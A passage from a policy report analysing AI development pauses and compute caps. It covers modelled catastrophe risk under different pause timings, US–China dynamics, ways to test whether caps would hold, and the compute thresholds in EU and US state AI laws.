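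A pause sets v to zero, which removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the existing model stays in use. Slowing down can do harm if nobody learns anything, because the company takes the same steps but spends more months with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

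The scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company can delay by at most 12 months because of a rival's progress, so it has at most 30 months in total. Gan adds a limit on the combined hazard from three companies of 0.0492 a month, equivalent to a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so reaching the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety research, for a total of at least 17.2 months. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take all 30 months. If it were any less productive, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

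Gan then constructs a policy that comes close to this limit. For 12 months, the company stops advancing capabilities and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the company has four times as much, and that path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety research. This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes full productivity, so the comparison understates the improvement. The drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months.

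### Two uses for the extra compute

Gan's policy relies on the same compute that creates an overhang. The company can use the surplus for safety if it repeats the old path at the old speed, but if it again puts half its compute into capability research, it advances faster than it would have without the pause.

Gan also models this faster restart and finds that a pause can still reduce risk. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing from it. Waiting is fairly safe because the first model is weak, and the company later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk instead.

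This result assumes that a step forward is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. People who worry about overhang expect a sudden advance to be more dangerous, because researchers have less time to notice and correct faults. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk in that case. Repeating the old path avoids that problem, but only if the pause is followed by an enforced cap that holds the company to an eighth of its compute for capability research.

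### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are judgements. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from figures that the AI Futures Project offered as examples. The project guessed that strict regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40% without losing the lead to China. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. No experiment supports that figure. The 75% is also far above the median of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

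Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does. Over 30 months, compute would grow 32-fold while the company earned nothing from customers, so the growth would need another source of funding. Slower growth would weaken the policy but not ruin it. In a simplified version of the scenario, the productivity needed is at most 17% above the theoretical minimum even if compute doesn't grow.

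A more serious doubt is whether lessons from today's models will protect people from much stronger ones. This is also what divides Amodei from those who wanted an earlier pause. If half the knowledge loses its value as capability rises, Gan's policy fails at the assumed productivity. Gan separately compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which compute moves from capability research to safety:

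| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and early lessons fade, and even with both conditions the gain is three percentage points. Gan counts months from when AI fully automates coding, so the table doesn't show whether 2023 was too early to pause. But it is a reason to be careful with the AI Futures Project's preference for saving most of the delay until AI is more capable. At the ordinary rate of learning, a pause that begins after month 15.9 adds more danger than it removes, because the company is already using a dangerous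 model.

### Rivals

The 12-month deadline is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up if the United States halted. The American lead is only about four to eight months, but a halt would also slow Chinese companies, because they distill American models and use American algorithms. A pause by the United States alone could therefore gain about a year at most before the country lost its lead. Scher and colleagues' estimate was closer to six months.

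If weak security lets China steal American models soon after companies train them, racing ahead gives China the same advances. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capability research while rapidly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead over China once AI reaches superhuman levels.

A single company usually has less time for a pause than a country does, because it also has domestic competitors. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", which lasts only until others catch up, and dropping out of the race. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, but the remaining companies still create the danger.

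As Anthropic's first step, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes this step, comparing the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon that needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic could keep using its older models. Amodei described the wait as an experiment, and it may be useful as one, but it gives safety researchers very little time.

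Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the one-year American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan uses the lead as time for diplomacy, so if the talks failed, the United States would have less of its lead left for caution later.

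Carlsmith argues that countries may prefer to hold back if their rivals do, which would leave more room for negotiation than if they preferred to race regardless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have reason to hold back too. A race can therefore sustain itself, as can mutual restraint, and expecting a rival to race can lead it to do so.

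Each government's incentives depend on how dangerous it believes racing is. With Carlsmith's numbers, holding back is better if a world of shared power is worth more than about 56% as much as one the government's own country leads (0.5 divided by 0.9). A government that put the risks at 5% for racing and 1% for restraint would need the shared world to be worth about 96% as much. It might race even if its rival had stopped, so evidence that convinced both sides of the danger could do more for an agreement than promises would.

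Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably hold a limit for a few years but doubts it could for decades, because better methods would let secret projects catch up. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, catching up takes one year.

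### Deciding when to resume

Even if everyone obeys a pause, people go on dying of causes that advanced AI might prevent, and civilisation remains exposed to other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying from such causes at about 0.75% a year, and humanity's risk from other catastrophes at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The early years of a pause could easily exceed that if safety research works at all. Later years might not, so Carlsmith objects to keeping a pause in place until somebody can prove that AI is safe.

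Applying such a standard would be difficult between rival countries. A national regulator could examine a company's evidence of safety in confidence, but an international body would have staff from rival states, and the United States would expect any algorithms they saw to reach China. Secret projects could then use those algorithms, which would shorten how long the remaining limits could hold. Governments could share the algorithms openly, but the leading country would give up much of its advantage. Without an accepted way to approve the next models, the pause is more likely to end suddenly, through expiry or collapse, and release an overhang.

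## How can claims about the reliability of pauses and caps be tested?

No government has ever capped the compute that developers may use to train AI, so there is no record of caps that held or failed. The claim that a cap would be reliable combines predictions about technology, inspectors and governments. No single experiment could test them all, but researchers can test some of them separately.

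### What would count against each part

| Statement | Observation that would count against it | Can anyone run the test now? | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rises little when training compute stays fixed | Models below a fixed limit soon match ones that used far more | Yes, with past models | Developers learn from models above the limit |
| Researchers find fewer improvements with less compute | Teams with a tenth of the compute make as much progress | Yes, on small problems | Small improvements may not work at the frontier |
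| Existing models are safe enough to keep | One shows a dangerous ability after cheap further training | Partly | Tests can miss abilities |
| Inspectors detect violations | They miss a training run that a test team has hidden | Yes, at known sites | A government could hide a whole site |
| Governments keep the limit for the promised time | They withdraw, repeal it or refuse inspections | No, except by comparison with other treaties | AI may give them stronger reasons to leave |
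| The limit starts before the point of no return | An existing model leads to a catastrophe | No | Nobody can safely run the experiment |

Detection is the easiest part to test, because testers can repeat the trial. A team hides forbidden training jobs among ordinary ones on a cluster, and auditors who don't know when or where try to find them. If the auditors caught all of 59 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of similar runs, since auditors who catch only 95% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The result would apply only to runs like those in the trials. IFP recommends that a consortium of government and industry give companies and nonprofits access to hardware for such work, and run prize competitions for verification methods.

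To find out how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to contain, somebody would have to build more and more capable models until one could not be contained. Researchers can measure warning signs, such as how well a model finds software flaws or designs experiments, but they have to guess what level of each ability is too dangerous.

### What if governments had capped training at GPT-4's level?

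Past models provide a rough test of whether capability rises under a fixed compute limit. Suppose that in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, every government had banned training runs larger than GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and training time that GPT-4's run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Several later models matched or beat GPT-4 with less compute, or probably did. Their capabilities can be compared with GPT-4's on two scales, the one in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the ten-benchmark index that Aaron Scher used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

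| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Score | GPT-4's score on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Unpublished | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 65.9 | 21.5 |

Claude 3 Opus, the earliest case, is the weakest because Anthropic didn't publish its training compute and Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. Using that figure to show that Opus got high scores from little compute would be circular. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and even a smaller underestimate would put Opus above the cap. GPT-4o mini doesn't appear on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but OpenAI may have trained it on the output of a larger model.

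Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, is a better case because Epoch AI could calculate its compute directly, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's method would have estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ from the model's benchmark scores alone, almost the same as for Opus. Qwen2.5-72B therefore seems to have performed about as well as Opus, and so about as well as GPT-4, with less than 40% of GPT-4's compute. This suggests developers could match GPT-4 well below the cap within about 18 months. Scher's trend line suggests similar progress, with the compute needed to score 20 on his index falling 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in all.

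The more important question is how far developers could have gone beyond GPT-4 under the cap. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored three times as high as GPT-4 with less than a fifth of the compute. In Scher's full dataset, the first model to reach a score of 65 came out on 9 July 2025, the day xAI released Grok 4, which used far more compute than the cap would allow. DeepSeek's model reached the same score 12 weeks later. Taken literally, the comparison implies that by September 2025 the cap would have held developers back by only 12 weeks on these benchmarks.

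The progress of developers below an imaginary cap is very unlikely to match what would have happened under a real one, because those developers could learn from others above the cap. They could train on the answers of larger models, copy published methods, and focus on approaches that a richer company had already shown to work. Ho points out in an Epoch AI article that training on another model's answers, known as distillation, can't take developers beyond the best model available to learn from. Under a global cap, that model would have been GPT-4 or one built within the limit.

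Leaving distilled models out of the comparison would help if anyone could identify them, but developers seldom say whether they used another model's output. Even when they do, the model's compute can still be uncertain. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had not used any larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.81 in June 2024. But Epoch AI's compute estimate for that model, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also comes from benchmark scores, so the true figure could easily be on either side of the cap.

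Some of the later progress might have happened even under a cap. Ho thinks reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but becomes valuable at about GPT-4's size, which the cap would have allowed. A cap might also have pushed the best-funded researchers towards methods that work in smaller runs, which Barnett considers plausible. That shift would make a real cap lose its effect faster than the retrospective implies, but learning from larger models probably matters more.

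The retrospective is therefore a better guide to a cap adopted by one country alone than to a global cap. When one country acts alone, developers elsewhere keep training larger models, and those under the cap can learn from them, as they did between 2023 and 2025. The retrospective probably overstates how quickly a global cap would lose its effect.

### Export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This gives researchers a natural experiment, in which an outside event limits compute for one group of developers but not for another.

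Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models vary. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release but was still behind the American frontier. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the latest American models on cyber tests.

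Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%. This figure is a difference in scores, so it can be consistent with a lag of seven or eight months. Two models can score almost the same on tests that are easy for both, even if one came out much later.

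The choice of tests also matters. Moonshot AI published results for its Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). CAISI's figure is probably a better guide than results on benchmarks the developer selected.

A developer can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in ability grows. When time horizon doubles every seven months, a developer seven months behind has half the leader's time horizon. When it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest measurements suggest, the same developer has about a quarter.

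At first sight, seven months is discouraging for supporters of caps, since years of restrictions seem to have achieved so little. But the restrictions leak in three ways:

- **Smuggling** gives Chinese developers chips that the controls should have denied them, so official sales understate their compute.
- **Cloud access** lets them rent computing power in other countries without importing any chips.
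- **Distillation** lets them learn from American models that took far more compute to train.

Smuggling, cloud access and distillation all make the export controls look weaker than a well-enforced global cap would be. Smuggling and cloud access give restricted developers some of the compute that the controls were meant to deny them. Distillation gives them some of the capabilities that other companies used their own compute to develop, and a global cap would limit those companies too. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, though he says it doesn't account for all of China's progress.

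Other differences between the countries bias the comparison in the opposite direction. American companies had a head start and more money, with $285.9 billion of private investment by Stanford's figures, so China might have lagged even with unlimited chips. Nobody knows what the gap would have been without controls, so the seven-month gap could overstate or understate their effect.

Barnett concludes more narrowly from the experiments behind past innovations that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the research. He lists 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3, 5 of which DeepSeek developed itself. This shows that a developer with restricted access to chips can still produce new methods, although the count may be inflated because companies tend to cite their own work.

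A sudden change in enforcement would be more informative than the current average lag. IFP wants the US government to close gaps in the chip controls and help companies prevent distillation. If the government did both on a known date and the lag then grew from seven months to 14, the case for compute limits would be much stronger. If the lag stayed the same for two years, even though inspectors could show that the leaks had stopped, the case would be weaker.

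### Giving researchers less compute

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers could learn little more about a software intelligence explosion from statistics on past AI progress, and should run experiments instead. They proposed three kinds. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers. Another would check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The third would separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms.

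Random assignment matters because well-funded teams also tend to have better staff and data. In a simple version, 60 similar teams would work on the same problem, and a random half would get ten times as much compute as the rest. If compute accounts for 0.67 of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the extra compute would multiply research input by 10⁰·⁶⁷, or about 4.7. If the teams with more compute progressed only slightly faster, compute would be a weaker bottleneck than the estimate implies, and a cap on experiments would slow software progress less than its supporters hope.

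No such trial with human researchers appears to have been published by December 2026. The nearest completed work is the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, in which each AI researcher had 40 hours on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours to finish. At a third of peak speed, 40 hours on the chip provides about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than the experiments in the original transformer paper used. The benchmark measures how efficiently models use a fixed compute budget, but because every model gets the same budget, it doesn't show how progress changes with compute.

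Researchers can now run that experiment, at least with AI agents as the subjects. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the budget runs out, it stops even a training run in progress. Researchers can change the budget while holding everything else fixed, then plot results against compute.

Agents may also waste the compute they are given. In an experiment in *MLS-Bench* (2026), five AI agents worked on language-model pretraining. Normally, each agent could make three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. The experimenters turned the compute for the first two runs into a budget that agents could divide among experiments of any size. Most did worse under this arrangement. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and was the only one to improve, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. These agents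 lacked judgement as well as compute, so cutting their budgets might have done little harm to their results. Jaffe and Sherburn's later results suggest that newer models choose experiments much better, so the effect of a cap on research could change from year to year.

None of this transfers easily to frontier companies. METR (2026) notes that AI research benchmarks often lack a human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work, and that many of their problems are unlike frontier research. An agent might do well on a textbook problem without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have refined for years. METR also considers it very difficult to run an accurate experiment on how much AI help raises researchers' productivity. An experiment that varied researchers' compute would face many of the same problems, since companies would have to ration compute that they are competing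 to use.

### Separating data from algorithms, and small models from large ones

Researchers have run versions of the other two experiments. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports the most direct attempt to separate the effects of data and algorithms. Patel and Han trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven datasets. Adding one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, which means better data helped about equally whichever recipe they used. They ran each combination only once, so some of the remaining 12% may be noise.

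*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to control the training data carefully. It tested whether Canon, an architecture change that had helped in small artificial experiments, also helped in larger models. In separate runs by Nvidia with equal compute, three popular datasets gave average scores of 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1. That seven-point range was larger than the gain from Canon, so if the researchers had let the data vary, they could easily have mistaken an improvement from the data for one from the architecture.

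Combining results from separate experiments can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM by multiplying the gains they had measured for individual innovations, including the transformer, but they measured a 7.9-fold improvement when they put the same innovations in one model.

The hardest question is whether results hold at larger scale. Henry Josephson, an AI governance researcher, calls it a crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Researchers can keep making progress under a cap if small runs are enough to recognise the best methods, but if they need large runs, a cap slows discovery as well as training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Experimenters would have to test such a method at many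 sizes to detect this. In Patel and Han's experiment, a large and varied dataset called the Pile did worse than a much smaller one, but they expect the order to reverse in bigger runs.

Outsiders can't run tests anywhere near frontier scale. GPT-4's training run was about two million times as large as Patel and Han's largest, and GPT-6 Astra's is estimated to be about 94 million times as large. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

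A few companies could run much better tests of these claims. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At 20 a month, one run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would still occupy the whole site for more than two months, and a fair comparison needs several runs at several sizes. The companies that can afford this have little reason to publish the results, because doing so would help their competitors. A cap would also forbid the largest tests, so nobody could check whether a method discovered under the limit would work above it.

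### Why an average can't establish reliability

A cap fails when the most successful developer gets past it, so even perfect measurements of the average trend wouldn't show that a cap is reliable.

Suppose ten developers work under a cap with a hundredfold margin. A typical developer cuts the compute it needs threefold a year, and about one in six cuts it at least sixfold. (The logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2.) The typical developer uses up the margin in 4.2 years. The fastest of the ten most likely improves about 8.5-fold a year and uses it up in 2.2 years. A government that wanted to be 95% sure that no developer had used up the margin could rely on the cap for only 1.6 years. The spread in rates is invented, but any spread makes the safe period shorter than the average rate suggests.

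Trends in AI progress also give unreliable warning of an acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method could detect it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A government that tightened its cap after every such report would often do so needlessly, but waiting for more data could delay its response to a real acceleration by months.

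Repeated trials can bound the failure rate of an inspection method, but not of a global cap. By the same arithmetic as for hidden training runs, it would take 59 independent caps, all successful, to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such caps hold, and there is only one world to try them in. A prize for the most capable model below 10²⁴ FLOP could refute the claim that a cap at that level is safe, if it produced a dangerous model. If it didn't, that would show only that the contestants had failed in the time they had. Organisers would also need to stop the contest well short of dangerous abilities.

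A case for the reliability of a pause or cap has to rest on wide margins, hard tests of each part, and an allowance for methods nobody has thought of. The size of that allowance is a judgement and should be public so that others can dispute it.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Some arguments on each side can't be tested because they fit any outcome. Someone who says "any pause is too late" can point to a dangerous model that appears during a pause as proof, or say the danger is hidden or delayed if none appears. The claim that "developers will always find a way round" a cap can't be refuted either, since a cap that has held for five years might still fail in the sixth. Supporters of limits can likewise say that a failed cap was too loose or badly enforced, and credit the cap if no disaster happens.

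Even if a claim about the reliability of pauses or caps is true, a government can't use it to choose between policies until somebody says what evidence would count against it. A useful forecast specifies a capability, a cap, a period and a probability.

Scher made a forecast of nearly this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index he used, with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and gave an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. A commenter who had argued with him at length that his method was unreliable gave a central estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The two predictions amount to 20-fold and 13-fold reductions in compute, and each is well within the other's interval. Scoring the forecasts requires the original version of the index, because its publisher changes the tests over time.

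For a cap, a forecast might read as follows:

*By 31 December 2028, somebody will train a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP that solves at least 86 of the 226 security challenges that Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra, with the same inference budget. The total includes the compute of any model whose output it learned from.*

Astra solved 86, and its estimated training compute is 94 times the limit. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year from Astra's release in September 2026, a developer meets the target within the limit in about September 2028. If it falls threefold a year, this happens in late 2030. Testing the forecast would therefore distinguish between two rates that people now defend with the same historical data. Counting the compute of teacher models removes the main confound in the GPT-4 retrospective, although developers could still copy methods from larger projects.

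Suppose a sceptic of caps gives a predicted event an 80% chance and a supporter gives it 10%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the sceptic's view by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the supporter's view by 4.5 to 1 (90% divided by 20%). Neither result would settle whether governments could enforce a cap. Testing that needs a separate forecast that applies only if they adopt one.

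Someone who believes that any pause is too late could make a similar commitment by naming an existing model, a modest compute budget for further training, and the dangerous ability they expect the model to gain by a certain date. Testers could then look for early signs of that ability in a secure setting and stop before the model gains it.

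## How do compute thresholds in law differ from a cap?

The European Union and several American states have written compute thresholds into law, but none of these laws forbids training above the threshold.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

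Both the provider and the European Commission can challenge the presumption. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception because specific characteristics make it safe, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The legal criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the dataset.

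President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Heim (2024) explains in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that companies had to tell the government about their plans for models above these thresholds and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, but three US states have since adopted the 10²⁶ figure.

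California's law, SB 53, came first. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. Only they face the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation.

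The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two tests. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the New York act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies compulsory yearly audits as the notable difference between the Illinois act and the other two laws.

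| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the main duties | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| US order (2023 to 2025) | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | Tell the government about training plans, share safety test results |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days |
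| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | $500 million | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | $500 million | As in New York, with the framework and independent audits starting in 2028 |

### How close the laws come to a ban

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act sets no maximum for training compute, though a company that expected to lose the European market might decide not to train a model.

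The laws in New York and Illinois are worded most like a ban. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. New York's statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and its law doesn't require officials to judge whether the model is safe, as a licensing system might. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

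A company could also bind itself by promising in its published framework to stop training at a certain level of ability, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of training. The computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $150 million if an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, as Heim assumes, and runs at a third of its peak speed.

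### Why lawmakers start with compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and the AI Act relies on this. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's preamble, which says that providers allocate compute in advance and so should know early that a model will pass the threshold. Regulators can then ask for precautions during training, such as better protection against theft of the model's weights, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late for these.

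Heim adds that outsiders can check compute without learning a developer's secrets. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used without looking at its code or data. Developers also have a reason not to cheat, because cutting compute to avoid the rules usually results in a weaker model. If the threshold were based on a benchmark score, a developer might lower the score without making the model less capable.

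A compute threshold also spares small developers. On the same assumptions as before, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $15 million in computing. Most university groups and startups use far less computing than that, and they can show it without paying for safety tests.

### Why compute may be the wrong filter

In the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds work against developers' incentives. He contrasts them with American banking rules that depend on how much capital a bank holds. Banks generally want to grow, even if growth brings stricter rules. Compute is a cost, so AI developers already want to use less of it for any given result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. His example is Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. About a year after GPT-4's release, it had an open model that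 outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

This objection is strongest for developers behind the frontier. Leading developers have used better methods to build more capable models as well as ones that need less compute, and the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra is about 45 times that of GPT-4. A threshold will therefore still cover some of the most capable models, even as it misses more and more models that match older ones.

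Compute is also a poorer measure of a model's ability than it used to be. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so a single total was a reasonable guide to ability. Developers now also build reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Building them can take a great deal of compute, which the rules generally don't count. Even a complete total would understate the gains from reasoning training, tools and longer thinking.

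The European Commission acknowledges in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model below the Act's compute threshold could still pose systemic risks through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model.

Regulators can close some of the gaps in compute thresholds by changing what they count. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the European Commission's guidelines include the teacher model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model. The American state laws count later changes to a model but don't mention the compute of a separate teacher model.

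Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models worth examining. Epoch AI, which has criticized thresholds, still expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. But in 2026 some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which counts against that view. If Anthropic's figures cover the same training stages as the state laws, those models are not legally "frontier models", however capable they are, and the laws would not require a risk summary for them. Anthropic publishes such assessments anyway, but a more secretive company could choose not to.

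### Changing the number

When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 probably passed that figure in 2025, judging by Toby Ord's estimate, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is 9 × 10²⁶. The number of models above 10²⁶ is uncertain because many totals are unpublished.

Counts of models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP are also rough. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30, but takes the figure from another outlet's account of Epoch AI's data. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

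Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. Better methods are a reason to lower it if it marks a level of danger, as a cap does, while larger training runs are a reason to raise it if it marks the frontier. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Heim objects to the second example because efficient hardware makes an operation cheaper but doesn't change how much it improves a model.

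Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

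In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. New York's first report with recommended changes is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have been more flexible because a new state body would have set the compute figure itself from 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

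California wants its definition to follow the frontier, which would normally mean raising the threshold. But smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute, so a higher threshold can miss them. Ball argues that a rising threshold would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while a fixed one would eventually cover much of the industry. California's legislature partly shares this concern. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

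### Thresholds on the developer

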